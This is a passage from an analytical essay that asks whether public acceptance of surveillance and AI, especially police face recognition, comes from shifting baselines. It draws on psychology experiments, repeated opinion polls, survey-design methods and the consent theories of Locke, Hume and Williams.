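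Harvard dismissed Francesca Gino in May 2025 after an investigation into alleged research misconduct, according to GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025). Gino denies any misconduct in a statement quoted in Byrne's *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (2025). The studies at issue date from 2012 to 2020, as reported in Particle.news' *Harvard Revokes Francesca Gino's Tenure Over Data Manipulation Allegations*, so they do not include the 2009 paper. That paper's failed replication is still reason enough not to rely on it.

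Two other experiments compared small and large steps, but they studied wrongdoers rather than onlookers. In one, 86 students played the head of a construction company bidding for work. Some could bribe an official with a private holiday straight away. Others could first invite the official to a banquet and offer the holiday later. The banquet gave them an advantage in a quarter of the later bidding rounds. The two routes cost the same, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*. Pacific Standard's *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior* reports that the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher when students could go straight to it. If a fifth of the gradual group had offered the holiday, those odds would mean that about 55 per cent of the other group had done so.

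The other experiment found the reverse, with people cheating at twice the rate when the opportunities started small and grew, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*. These conflicting results may help explain how people in a company or police force persuade themselves to take a step, but neither experiment measured whether the public would accept it.

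### When offences become rarer or more common

A moving standard can also make people stricter. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked 48 Harvard students to judge whether each of 800 computer-generated faces was a threat. At first, half the faces came from the threatening end of the range. When that share fell to 6 per cent for one group, those students began to see threats in faces they had earlier judged harmless. Students who kept seeing the original mixture did not change how they judged the faces.

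In another study, 84 students acted as an ethics board and judged 240 research proposals. For one group, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 per cent. These students then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals, such as a plan to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it is a remedy for itching.

If people judge surveillance in the same way, a successful ban could make them object to things they used to ignore. Residents of a city that has stopped police face recognition might start to worry about doorbell cameras. Bringing the technology back would have the opposite effect, because a borderline system would look less intrusive as intrusive ones became more common. Levari and colleagues tested the effect of rising prevalence only with coloured dots. In a study of 22 students, those who saw blue dots become more common grew less likely to call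 a purplish dot blue, while those who saw a steady mixture did not change.

Levari and colleagues also compared gradual with sudden change. They split 37 students into three groups: one saw blue dots become rare in stages, another saw them become rare at once, and a third saw no change. The first two groups widened their idea of blue by about the same amount. A study this small could easily miss a modest difference, and both groups saw the same low share of blue dots for three-quarters of the trials after the change began. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that standards move further when change comes in small steps.

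Trying to be consistent did not prevent the shift. In a study of 91 students, some were told to keep their answers consistent, and some of those could also win a $10 bonus for doing so. The bonus weakened the shift but did not remove it. Judges and regulators who are determined to apply an old standard may therefore drift too, though unlike the students, they can check themselves against written rules and earlier decisions.

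It is unclear how general the effect is. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, point out that researchers found it in judgements of women's body size but not men's, and that it may be only a passing response to what people have just seen. McDonagh (2025) varied the share of angry faces between 25 and 75 per cent in three experiments and found no change in people's bias towards seeing anger. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that people doing visual searches usually miss more targets when targets are rare, which is the opposite of what Levari's students did. Clearer Thinking failed to replicate a related study of body images, but this is weak evidence against the effect because participants rarely saw the pictures most likely to reveal it.

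Albrecht and Spektor also describe a later finding by Levari that the effect shrinks or disappears if the rare category comes to include more extreme examples. If the same is true of surveillance, one notorious product, such as Clearview AI, could make milder products seem acceptable even as intrusive products become rarer overall.

### Hearing about the same wrongdoing again

Levari's students judged a changing mixture of cases. People may also react less to a single offence because they keep hearing about it, which is called habituation. Pillai, Fazio and Effron tested this outside the laboratory in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*. For 15 days they texted 607 people in the United States news headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. On day 16, participants rated both these headlines and new ones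 from 0 to 100, where 100 meant extremely unethical.

Participants rated the repeated wrongdoing at 79.40 on average and the new wrongdoing at 80.85. The difference is statistically significant but very small, about half the three-point effect in earlier laboratory studies. Each doubling of the number of views lowered the rating by about 0.55 points, so a headline seen 16 times would score about 2.2 points lower than one seen once. If the same curve continued, lowering the rating by ten points would take around 270,000 views.

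The effect seems to be real. In *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025) found a similar effect for false headlines, which people were less inclined to condemn after seeing them repeatedly. The study used a larger set of headlines and a plan that the journal had reviewed in advance.

Pillai and colleagues also asked participants how angry each headline made them and how unusual the behaviour seemed. Reduced anger accounted for about two-thirds of the fall in the ratings, and seeing the behaviour as less unusual accounted for about a sixth. A shifted baseline would work mainly through the sense of what is usual, so most of this small effect looks like habituation instead. The split is only suggestive, because this kind of analysis can't prove causation.

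People also found repeated headlines slightly more believable. Someone who reads about one data scandal after another may therefore believe the reports more and mind them a little less. But people still thought the behaviour was seriously wrong after 16 views. They had also only read about it, and living with a camera or an automated decision for years could have a larger or different effect.

### How fast unusual weather becomes normal

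None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how a reference point moves over several years. The nearest measurement comes from *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change* (2019), in which Frances Moore and colleagues compared more than two billion Twitter posts with local temperatures across the continental United States. People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and time of year, but soon posted less if the same unusual temperatures kept returning.

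Moore and colleagues estimated that people judge the weather against what they experienced roughly two to eight years earlier. In the earlier model, a reference point about five years old corresponds to an *a* of about 0.2 per year, so if the weather changed steadily, people would react to about five years' worth of change.

Moore's group also measured the mood of the posts. Extreme temperatures continued to make people's posts more negative even after people had stopped commenting on the temperatures. People had come to treat them as normal without minding them any less. Someone counting only the comments would have concluded that people had adapted. A company could make the same mistake with a returning technology by treating a fall in complaints as approval.

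The five-year figure for weather may not apply to AI. Everyone experiences the weather every day and nobody can vote to stop it, whereas many people never knowingly encounter police face recognition. Nobody announces when a warm February stops seeming strange, but a refusal leaves a written record that critics can cite later, as Meta's did in 2026.

### Approval that arrives with the policy

Support for a policy can rise as soon as it begins. In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), the psychologist Kristin Laurin compared people's attitudes in the days before and after a change took effect. San Franciscans became more favourable to a ban on plastic water bottles, and Americans became more positive about Donald Trump's presidency after the inauguration. After Ontario banned smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, smokers recalled having smoked less in those places than they had reported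 before the ban.

A few days is too short to learn much about how a policy works. Laurin attributes the rise in approval to rationalisation, in which people find reasons to like something once they have to live with it. The Ontario result also resembles personal amnesia, since the smokers gave a different account of their own past. But Laurin followed attitudes for only a short time and could not assign policies at random. Approval also rose after changes that took effect on a single day, so the studies offer no evidence that small steps are necessary.

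On 3 January 2006 Stockholm began a trial congestion charge for drivers entering or leaving the city centre, using roadside cameras to read number plates. About a third of residents supported the charge shortly before it began, and about half did by that spring. The trial ended on 31 July, and in September a narrow majority of the city's voters chose to keep the charge. It returned permanently in August 2007, and by around 2011 support had reached roughly 70 per cent.

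Learning explains part of this rise. Traffic across the edge of the charging zone fell by about a fifth, which drivers could see, and the chaos that opponents had predicted did not occur. By the time residents voted, they had lived with the charge for seven months and then without it for seven weeks, so they could compare the two. Few people can make that comparison with a new AI system, because its owner seldom switches it off before asking their opinion.

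Rationalisation probably contributed too, since support kept growing after the main benefit was visible. Jonas Eliasson, a transport researcher who helped design the scheme, has said that when researchers later looked for the people who had changed their minds, most respondents thought they had always held the same view. Support had doubled, so many of them must have been wrong.

Support also rose in Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, after it introduced a charge in January 2013, even though it had less congestion to relieve. Maria Börjesson, Eliasson and Carl Hamilton surveyed residents before and after the start. In *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (2016), they concluded that neither better-than-expected results nor self-interest explained the rise, leaving a general preference for whatever arrangement is already in place as the remaining explanation. Even so, 57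 per cent of Gothenburg's voters opposed the charge in a 2014 referendum, although the city kept it.

The evidence from Stockholm therefore supports both explanations, while the evidence from Gothenburg better supports rationalisation. Each city introduced the whole charge on a single morning, and many people accepted it within a year or two. If the same happens with AI, a government that can survive the first months of protest may not need to divide a large change into small ones.

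### Cameras at home and AI in research

The best-known long test of surveillance at home is *Long-term effects of ubiquitous surveillance in the home* (2012). Antti Oulasvirta and colleagues put cameras and microphones in the homes of ten volunteer households in Finland and recorded how the residents used their computers, phones and televisions. After six months, the researchers reported annoyance, anxiety and sometimes anger among the residents, but no sign of serious harm to their mental health.

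Most residents got used to the equipment, partly by learning what to keep out of its view. Someone who undresses in the one room without a camera has adapted to surveillance without coming to approve of it. A change in household life could also upset this adjustment. The study was small, and everyone in it had volunteered. All the equipment was installed at once, so the study can't show whether adding one device a month would have made residents more accepting.

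Research on AI is mostly limited to surveys. In *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work*, Angelini and Lyrvall (2026) analysed answers from 3,785 doctoral students in 107 countries about how comfortable they were using AI for five research tasks. The largest group, 44 per cent, was fairly comfortable using it to track and summarise papers but much less so for writing, analysing data or designing experiments. Another 34 per cent were uncomfortable using it for any of the tasks.

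If people's baseline is whatever was common when they started, newer students should be more comfortable with AI than older ones. But Angelini and Lyrvall found no significant difference in attitudes between students in their first two years and those further on. This is a weak test because the two groups started only a few years apart and respondents chose to take part. Frequent users of AI were less likely to be uncomfortable with every task, but they may use AI often because they were already comfortable with it.

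### The missing experiment

These experiments only partly support the idea that people's reference point moves. People's judgments of what is threatening or unethical can depend on what they have recently seen, and the weather they find remarkable depends on the past few years. But no experiment described here reliably shows that small steps lead the public to accept something it would refuse if it came all at once. The study that seemed to show this failed to replicate, and Levari's dot experiment showed no effect from the pace of change.

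The missing experiment would randomly assign people to a gradual or a sudden introduction of the same AI capability. Suppose a large employer plans to use an AI assistant in meetings. In its full version, the assistant transcribes what people say, summarises it, measures how long each person speaks and gives managers a score for everyone's contribution. The employer would assign whole teams at random to one of four schedules, because colleagues in the same meeting have to use the same tool:

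- The gradual group gets one new function every two months and has the full version in month seven.
- The late group gets nothing until month seven, then the full version at once.
- The early group gets the full version in month one.
- The comparison group gets nothing until the study ends.

The main test would compare the gradual and late groups, which get the full version on the same day. The early group would show how much objection to a sudden change fades with time alone. If the early group is as accepting as the gradual group after a year, small steps merely avoid the initial protest.

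The study would need about 385 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50 to 60 per cent, if everyone answered independently. But colleagues influence one another, so with teams of 20 and a modest correlation of 0.05 between teammates' answers, it would need about 750 per group, or 3,000 people in all.

Everyone would answer the same questions each month, including whether they thought objecting would make any difference. Some randomly chosen participants would receive a vivid reminder of what meetings were like before the assistant, and others would read about a serious fault in it. At the end, each person would get a private switch that removed them from the recordings and scores, and managers would not be able to see who had used it. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

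| Explanation | Gradual group compared with late group in month seven | After the reminder | After news of the fault | Given the private switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference point has moved | More accepting | Objection partly returns | Little change | Most leave the assistant on |
| People have learned from use | More accepting, if the early functions worked well | Little change | Acceptance falls | Most leave it on |
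| People have given up | Fewer complaints, but no more approval | Little change | Few extra complaints | Many switch it off |

Informed consent complicates this design. An ethics board would normally require the researchers to tell participants at the start what the assistant might eventually do. People in the gradual group could then judge the first small step by where it might lead, as Gallagher did with the National Data Center. This would probably weaken any effect of small steps, so finding an effect despite the warning would be strong evidence that small steps change what people accept.

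Technology companies could test this more easily, because they often release a new feature to a random share of users first. They could give some users the whole feature at once and others one part at a time, then compare how many switch it off. But those users would not have agreed to take part in an experiment on what they will accept, and the company could keep the results private.

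## Whether public consent can be measured over time

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence on how acceptance changes comes from surveys of the public that repeat a question after several years. These surveys measure approval, which is only one of the two senses of public consent.

### Three surveys of face recognition

American voters have become somewhat more favourable to face recognition. In June 2019, a month after San Francisco's ban, 42 per cent supported its use in general. By August 2025 the figure was 48 per cent, according to Morning Consult's *Americans Have Grown More Comfortable With Facial Recognition Tech* (2025). The polling company questioned about 2,000 registered voters each time, which gives each result a margin of error of about 2 points. The margin on the difference between two separate samples is larger:

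1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Here *p* is the share who said yes and *n* is the number of people asked. The share rose from 42 per cent of 2,000 people to 48 per cent of 2,202. The margin of error for that change is 1.96 × √(0.000122 + 0.000113), or about 3 points. The 6-point rise is about twice that, so chance is a poor explanation for it.

The table applies the same check to Ritchie and Gray's two British polls, from the University of Reading article, and to a survey from MOPAC's *Public Voice Performance Overview*. MOPAC is the mayor of London's office for policing, which oversees the Metropolitan Police.

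| Question | Earlier | Later | Change | Margin on the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voters: support face recognition in general | 42% (2019) | 48% (2025) | +6 | ±3.0 |
| Britain: comfortable with police searches for people on watchlists | 79% (2020) | Almost 80% (2026) | +1 | ±3.4 |
| Britain: trust police to use it responsibly | 63% (2020) | About 55% (2026) | −8 | ±4.2 |
| London: support live use to identify violent criminals | 84% (year to June 2025) | 77% (year to June 2026) | −7 | About ±1.4 |

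Three of the four changes are larger than their margins of error. These margins are slightly too small because they omit the uncertainty added when pollsters weight their samples to match the population, but the same three changes would still exceed margins a fifth wider.

The change in coverage between Ritchie and Gray's two polls, from the whole UK to only England and Wales, can't explain the fall in trust. Scotland and Northern Ireland have about 11 per cent of the UK's people. If trust in England and Wales had been 55 per cent both times, trust in Scotland and Northern Ireland would have had to be 128 per cent to produce the 2020 figure. Support for particular uses hardly changed. It went from 90 to 89 per cent for criminal investigations and from 86 to 89 per cent for finding missing people.

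The American rise is harder to interpret. Support was measured only in 2019 and 2025, so it may have dropped during the protests of 2020 and then recovered. Republicans were 6 points more favourable than Democrats in 2019 and 12 points in 2025, and growing used to face recognition would not alone obviously explain the wider gap. Support also rose more in richer households, whose members, Morning Consult points out, probably encounter the technology more often at airports. That would fit either learning or a moving reference point.

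### Support for the technology and trust in the police

London has the largest of these surveys, with face-to-face interviews of more than 19,000 residents a year, which gives twelve-month figures a margin of error of about 1 percentage point (MOPAC, 2026). Support for live face recognition fell in the same year that trust in the Metropolitan Police fell from 74 to 70 per cent, so the drop in support may reflect declining trust in the police rather than opposition to the technology.

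Bradford, Yesberg and colleagues (2020) found in *Live facial recognition*, a London study, that trust in the police and belief in their legitimacy helped predict who would accept the technology. In the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), support was 81 per cent among people who trusted the police completely and 30 per cent among those who didn't trust them at all. Averaged over the survey's four levels of trust, support was about 31 percentage points higher among people who trusted the police.

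If 4 in every 100 Londoners lost trust in the police and then answered like others who distrust them, support would fall by about 1.2 points (4 × 0.31). It fell by 7 points, so a loss of trust on this scale explains only a small part of the drop, unless people who still say they trust the police have also become warier of them.

Timing could help settle this. On 1 October 2025 the BBC broadcast an investigation into officers at Charing Cross police station. Trust in the force, measured weekly, fell from 70–75 per cent to around 65 per cent, stayed there for about twelve weeks, and then recovered. If the broadcast also lowered support for face recognition, it should have dipped in the autumn and recovered by the spring. The Greater London Authority's *MOPAC Surveys* lists separate quarterly tables on live face recognition, so anyone can make the comparison.

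The size of the fall also depends on the starting year. In late 2022, MOPAC found 80 per cent support for using live face recognition to identify "serious criminals". Support has since fallen by 3 points. But the wording has changed from "serious" to "violent" criminals, and in 2022 the survey was still moving back to face-to-face interviews after using the telephone during the pandemic. The series shows no steady growth in acceptance, though police greatly expanded their use of the cameras over those years.

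### More use of AI, but no less concern

Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, has asked every year since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The concern figures below come from its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, except those in the last row, which come from *Americans and AI 2026*, by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026).

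| Share of US adults | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| The same, ages 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| The same, ages 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| The same, ages 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |
| Use ChatGPT | – | – | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |

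Concern has not fallen as use has grown. The share of adults who use ChatGPT more than doubled between 2023 and 2026, although Pew changed that question in 2026. Concern in June 2026 was the same as it had been three years earlier. Thirty per cent of adults say that using chatbots helps their productivity and 5 per cent say it hurts, but 63 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly. Under-30s worry more than older adults about AI's effect on society, even though younger people use chatbots more.

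Overall concern stayed flat between 2023 and 2026, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The total alone therefore doesn't show whether people changed their minds.

Pew Research Center (2026) reports a margin of error of 1.8 points for the latest wave, so the rise from 50 to 52 per cent since 2025 may be chance. The 14-point jump between December 2022 and the summer of 2023 is too large to be chance. Pew also changed the question's wording after 2021, when it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave recognising speech or pictures as examples, so a careful comparison should begin in 2022.

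British government data are patchier. *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) was the fourth wave of a tracker survey by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and no 2026 wave seems to have followed. In November 2025 DSIT began a new Public Engagement Survey, which has results up to March 2026 but no earlier year to compare them with. DSIT also warns against comparing some of the new results with those of an older survey, because the methods and questions changed.

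### How wording changes the answer

Polls taken within a year or two of each other can show almost any level of support for police technology, depending on the question.

| Survey | What people judged | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office, 2025 | A police van scanning passers-by for suspects: "always" acceptable | 24% |
| Police Foundation, 2026 (London) | Police using AI "generally" | 33% |
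| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2019 | Face recognition in day-to-day policing, with safeguards | 49% |
| Home Office, 2025 | The same van: "always" or "usually" acceptable | 59% |
| Home Office, 2025 | Face recognition in policing: support | 64% |
| Ipsos, 2026 | Forty new vans to find wanted criminals | 64% |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, 2019 | Face recognition in criminal investigations, with safeguards | 70% |
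| Home Office, 2025 | The same van: at least "sometimes" acceptable | 88% |

The three Home Office figures for the van come from the same people answering the same question. A campaigner could report that only a quarter accept the practice without reservation, while a minister could report that nearly nine in ten accept it. The largest group in between, 35 per cent, called it "usually" acceptable. Even firm opposition depends on the question. Of the 8 per cent who said police should never scan crowds for suspects, more than half then accepted it for murder, and only 30 per cent of them rejected it for every offence.

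People also respond differently to AI in general than to specific uses of it. The Police Foundation's *Polling Headlines* (2026) found that 40 per cent of Londoners opposed police use of AI in general and 33 per cent supported it, yet at least 60 per cent supported almost every specific use the pollsters described. Pew's question about AI in daily life is similarly general, so its results may overstate how many people would object to a particular product.

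Public acceptance of face recognition depends as much on where it is used as on why. The Home Office found that 81 per cent accepted live face recognition at airports, 61 per cent in shopping centres and on high streets, and 37 per cent on residential streets. In Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement*, 63 per cent of Americans thought it acceptable for police to scan people entering a large event, but only 31 per cent accepted scanning people as they walk down the street. If a poll asks about airports one year and streets the next, support will appear to collapse.

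Some survey questions include a condition that strongly influences the answer. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond face value* (2019) surveyed 4,109 UK adults about which uses of face recognition they would permit "assuming that appropriate safeguards are in place". Seventy per cent permitted it in criminal investigations, but 50 per cent agreed that companies shouldn't sell it to the police for the time being, so that the public could be consulted first. At least a fifth of respondents must have held both views, which is a reasonable position that a headline based on either answer alone would miss.

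In February 2026, Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* asked 970 adults in England and Wales whether they would accept a loss of privacy in public if it helped the police catch more criminals. In response, 53 per cent said they would, while 24 per cent thought protecting privacy was more important. The question assumes that the cameras work, but 17 per cent in the same poll did not believe that face recognition would reduce crime.

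The wording of a survey may affect its results more than who pays for it. Liberty, which campaigns for tighter limits on facial recognition, worked with the researchers behind King's College London's *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*, a survey of more than 2,000 adults in June 2025. POST describes its results as similar to those of the survey by the Home Office, which wants to expand the technology. The King's College researchers also asked what might change supporters' and opponents' minds. The answers could help distinguish people who would respond to better accuracy from those who wouldn't.

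Comparing surveys by different organisations is risky even when they seem to ask the same thing. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, set its 2025 results beside the Ada Lovelace Institute's from 2019. Comfort with using face recognition to prove one's identity appeared to rise from 61 to 65 per cent, and comfort with fingerprint recognition to fall from 83 to 73. It is unlikely that one person in ten turned against fingerprints in six years. In 2019 anyone who used a fingerprint to unlock a device counted as comfortable, but in 2025 people had to say how comfortable they felt. If a change in wording can produce a false fall of up to 10 points, a rise of 4 points is very weak evidence that opinion changed. The ICO warns readers not to compare the figures directly.

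### When a constant answer hides a changed standard

People asked the same survey question in different years may be judging different things. When someone calls a practice "acceptable", they may be comparing it with what police and companies already do. If what police and companies do changes, the answer can stay the same while the practice grows.

People in the ICO's focus groups often said that using face recognition on recorded footage "felt no different" from what they assumed police already did with security cameras. They were judging this use against their assumption about current practice, and that assumption will change as the practice does.

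The 79 or 80 per cent who were comfortable with watchlist searches in 2020 and 2026 could therefore have kept the same standard throughout, or they could have come to accept much more. The question didn't specify how often police would scan or how many people would be on the list, so respondents had to imagine those details. In 2020 a person might have pictured an occasional trial, and in 2026 a van that visits every month.

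The reference point in Pew's question can move over time, because "increased use" means an increase from whatever the respondent regards as the present level. In the simple model described earlier, objection levels off while exposure keeps rising, as long as the steps stay the same size. That model would produce the flat line Pew has found since 2023, but so would a public that made up its mind in 2023 and never reconsidered.

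One of Pew's older questions comes closer to measuring a baseline. Pew asked Americans to choose between two statements, that people "should assume they are being monitored" in public spaces and that they should have a right to privacy there. Sixty per cent chose the first and 39 per cent the second. Among those who thought widespread police use of face recognition was a good idea, 71 per cent chose the first, compared with 46 per cent of those who thought it was a bad idea. Repeating the question would show whether expectations had changed. But people can assume they are being watched and still think they have a right not to be, so it would be better to ask about each statement separately.

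### Panels that follow the same people

Most opinion surveys use a new sample each time, so they show only the net change. Suppose 790 people in 1,000 accept a practice in both 2020 and 2026. Perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps 150 people came to accept it while another 150 turned against it. Researchers can distinguish these cases with a panel survey, which questions the same people each time, and can then examine what happened to those who changed their minds.

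A panel can also detect smaller changes than separate samples can. If 10 per cent of a 1,000-person panel move from no to yes and 6 per cent move from yes to no, the net rise of 4 points has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. If two separate samples of 1,000 showed support rising from 80 to 84 per cent, the margin would be about 3.4 points.

The greatest advantage of a panel for studying shifting baselines is that it can test memory. Researchers can ask people in 2026 what they thought in 2020 and compare their answers with what they said at the time. In Stockholm, a panel would have measured personal amnesia directly by showing which residents misremembered their earlier view of the congestion charge.

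The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2019 survey would have been a good starting point for tracking consent over time. Of the 29 per cent who were uncomfortable with police use of facial recognition, 68 per cent gave the normalisation of surveillance as a reason. That is about a fifth of the public, and nobody seems to have asked them since whether they have got used to it.

People drop out of panels, and those who most dislike being watched may be among the first to stop answering a government survey. Repeated questions about face recognition can also make members more aware of it than other people are. Researchers can check for both problems by comparing the panel with a fresh sample.

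Two of the surveys here already draw on panels. Pew puts its AI question to members of its American Trends Panel, so it probably has several years of answers from many of the same people, but it reports each wave separately. The Home Office drew its 3,920 respondents from a standing panel of about 22,000 people and has so far published one wave.

### Cohort analysis and the arrival of new adults

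A population's opinion can change without anyone changing their mind, because young people become adults and older people die. Cohort analysis separates this replacement from changes of mind by following people born in the same years from one survey to the next, which makes it the natural test for generational amnesia.

Pew's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the change in opinion came from people changing their minds. From December 2022 to June 2026, the share of American adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points. About 6 per cent of the adults in the second survey had been under 18 at the time of the first. Even if all of these newcomers were concerned and replaced an equal number of people who were all unconcerned, replacement would add only about 6 points. Leaving aside migration and sampling error, more than half of the rise must therefore have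 come from people who changed their minds.

A realistic estimate is much smaller. If the new adults were as concerned as other adults under 30 in 2026 (55 per cent), and the people they replaced were as concerned as those over 65 in 2022 (45 per cent), replacement added 0.6 points (0.06 × 10). Nearly all of the change came from people who were adults throughout. Generational replacement is usually too slow to change the results much over three or four years.

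The age differences in attitudes to police face recognition are also the opposite of what we would expect from generational amnesia. The youngest adults grew up unlocking phones with their faces, so they should be the most relaxed about it. But in London in 2022, support for live use against serious criminals was 6 points below average among people aged 15 to 24 and 8 points above average among those over 65. The Home Office found the same tendency across England and Wales. An earlier Pew survey found it in the United States, where 52 per cent of people aged 50 and over thought widespread police use was a good idea, compared with 40 per cent of younger adults.

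This doesn't rule out a generational effect. Age itself may make older people more supportive, perhaps because they worry more about crime, and today's young adults could come to agree with them later. No survey can fully separate the effects of age, birth year and current events, because a person's age is always the survey year minus the year of birth. Researchers have to add an assumption that doesn't come from the survey data, for example that ageing has no effect on views of face recognition after 30.

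Pew publishes its AI results for four age groups every year, which is enough for rough calculations like the one above. MOPAC also breaks its results down by age. Neither has published a full cohort analysis of these questions, and wide age bands make a precise analysis difficult because people who were 18 to 29 in 2021 fall into two of Pew's groups by 2026.

### Anchoring vignettes

Panels and cohort analysis show who has changed their answer, but not whether they still understand the question the same way. Researchers can check this with anchoring vignettes, a few fixed, imaginary cases that people rate on the same scale as their own situation. If people now rate an unchanged case differently, their use of the scale has changed.

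The political scientist Gary King and colleagues developed the method in the early 2000s, mainly for comparing countries. In their best-known example, people in China rated their own say in government more highly than people in Mexico did. The order reversed once the researchers adjusted for how each group rated the same imaginary citizens.

The method should also work for two points in time. In the invented example below, residents rate how intrusive each practice is, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (extremely).

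| Practice | Average rating in 2026 | Average rating in 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Police compare a burglary suspect's picture with custody photographs | 2 | 1 |
| A van scans shoppers for one day and deletes faces that don't match | 5 | 3 |
| Fixed cameras scan everyone in the town centre every day | 8 | 5 |
| What police do in your area now | 5 | 5 |

An ordinary survey would include only the last row and find no change. The other rows show that people considered local policing about as intrusive as the van in 2026, and about as intrusive as the fixed cameras in 2036. Police are doing more, and people have adjusted their ratings to match. If the three fixed cases had still been rated 2, 5 and 8, the constant 5 in the last row would mean that people saw no real increase.

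The comparison works only if people in 2026 and 2036 picture the same thing when they read a description, and if they rate the imaginary cases by the same standard as their own area. Both conditions become harder to meet over ten years. A reader in 2036 may assume that any camera also recognises faces, or that using a van to scan faces is old-fashioned and harmless. It helps if the descriptions state precisely how many people the cameras scan, how long police keep the data and how many alerts are wrong.

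Vignettes also can't show why a standard changed, so researchers would have to combine them with questions about accuracy, memories of earlier practice and whether objecting makes any difference.

None of the surveys described here uses anchoring vignettes. The Home Office came closest by giving people four short scenarios, including one in which a van scans passers-by and an officer checks each match before approaching anyone, and it published the full text. But it didn't ask people to rate current practice in their own area on the same scale. All four scenarios also describe things that police already do. A useful set would include at least one practice well beyond what police do now, such as permanent cameras across a whole city, so that researchers could see whether the limit of what people accept changes over time.

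### What surveys can track now

| Survey | Question repeated | Same people followed | Age groups compared over time | Anchoring vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, AI in daily life | Every year, same wording since 2022 | Drawn from a panel, but reported as snapshots | Yes, in four bands | No |
| MOPAC, live face recognition | Quarterly since late 2024 | No | Possible from its breakdowns | No |
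| Morning Consult, face recognition | 2019 and 2025 | No | Partly | No |
| Ritchie and Gray, police use | 2020 and 2026 | No | Not reported | No |
| Home Office, police use | Not yet | Drawn from a panel | Not yet | No, but has fixed scenarios |

Researchers can already track public approval of a few specific uses of AI, at least in London, and check whether it changes with trust in the police. They can also track general concern about AI in the United States by age. They can't yet tell whether the standards people apply when they answer have changed, because no survey has measured those standards twice.

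Smaller groups are harder to track, and they include some of the people most affected by mistakes. The Home Office recruited extra respondents from ethnic minorities and still had only 207 Black respondents. With two samples of that size, support among Black people would have to change by about 9 points before anyone could distinguish the change from chance. MOPAC's much larger survey could detect a smaller change, but only in London.

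Researchers also cannot recover most of the public's earlier standards. When Google's chairman said in 2011 that the company had withheld its face identification tool, no pollster was asking the public about fixed scenarios of this kind. A survey series that begins in 2025 will use public attitudes in 2025 as its baseline, and those attitudes will already reflect whatever people had got used to by then.

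The Home Office surveyed people about police use of face recognition in January 2025, early enough to be useful in most of England and Wales. It announced face recognition vans for seven more forces seven months later. Only 11 per cent of the people who knew that police used face recognition had seen or heard of it in their own area. If the Home Office put the survey's four scenarios to the same people now, it could compare those whose local force has since acquired a van with those whose force has not.

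## Whether approval given afterwards counts as consent

In the invented example of anchoring vignettes, residents in 2036 thought fixed cameras about as intrusive as a one-day van had seemed in 2026. If they then voted to keep the cameras, the vote would show that they approved, but not that the police had been right to install them, because living with the cameras may have helped produce the approval.

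*In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), by the philosopher Bernard Williams, argues that people's acceptance of a justification for power doesn't count if that same power produced the acceptance. Williams had coercive governments in mind. A default setting or a camera network influences people more gently, and people rarely form a view of any practice without some influence from the practice itself, so it is hard to decide how much to discount their approval for that influence.

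### Locke's traveller and Hume's sleeping passenger

Governments claim authority over people who never agreed to it. Locke argued in *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that anyone who enjoys any part of a country tacitly consents to its government, whether by owning land, lodging there for a week or "barely travelling freely on the highway". By that reasoning, a commuter who walks past a face recognition van has consented to being scanned.

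Locke claimed less for tacit consent than that example suggests. He held that the obligation ends when the enjoyment does, and that becoming a member of a society takes an express promise, not just living quietly under its government. At most, the commuter has agreed to follow the rules of the street while using it.

In *Of the Original Contract*, Hume thought even that was too much to infer. A poor labourer who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day can't really leave the country. We might as well claim that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep freely accepts the captain's rule by staying aboard, though he would drown if he jumped off. Hume allowed that people can consent tacitly, but only if they believe the matter depends on their choice. The best example is a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its laws. Someone who reads about Microsoft's Recall and turns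 it on resembles the settler, while a friend who sends that person disappearing messages, which Recall then saves, is more like the sleeping passenger.

Hume also explained why silence is weak evidence of consent. Suppose a usurper rules for a dozen years, so tightly that nobody complains, and then the old king returns to general joy. The people lived quietly under both rulers, so their quietness can't be what gives the king his title. Hume noticed shifting baselines too, writing that time "accustoms the nation to regard" a family it once considered usurpers as lawful rulers.

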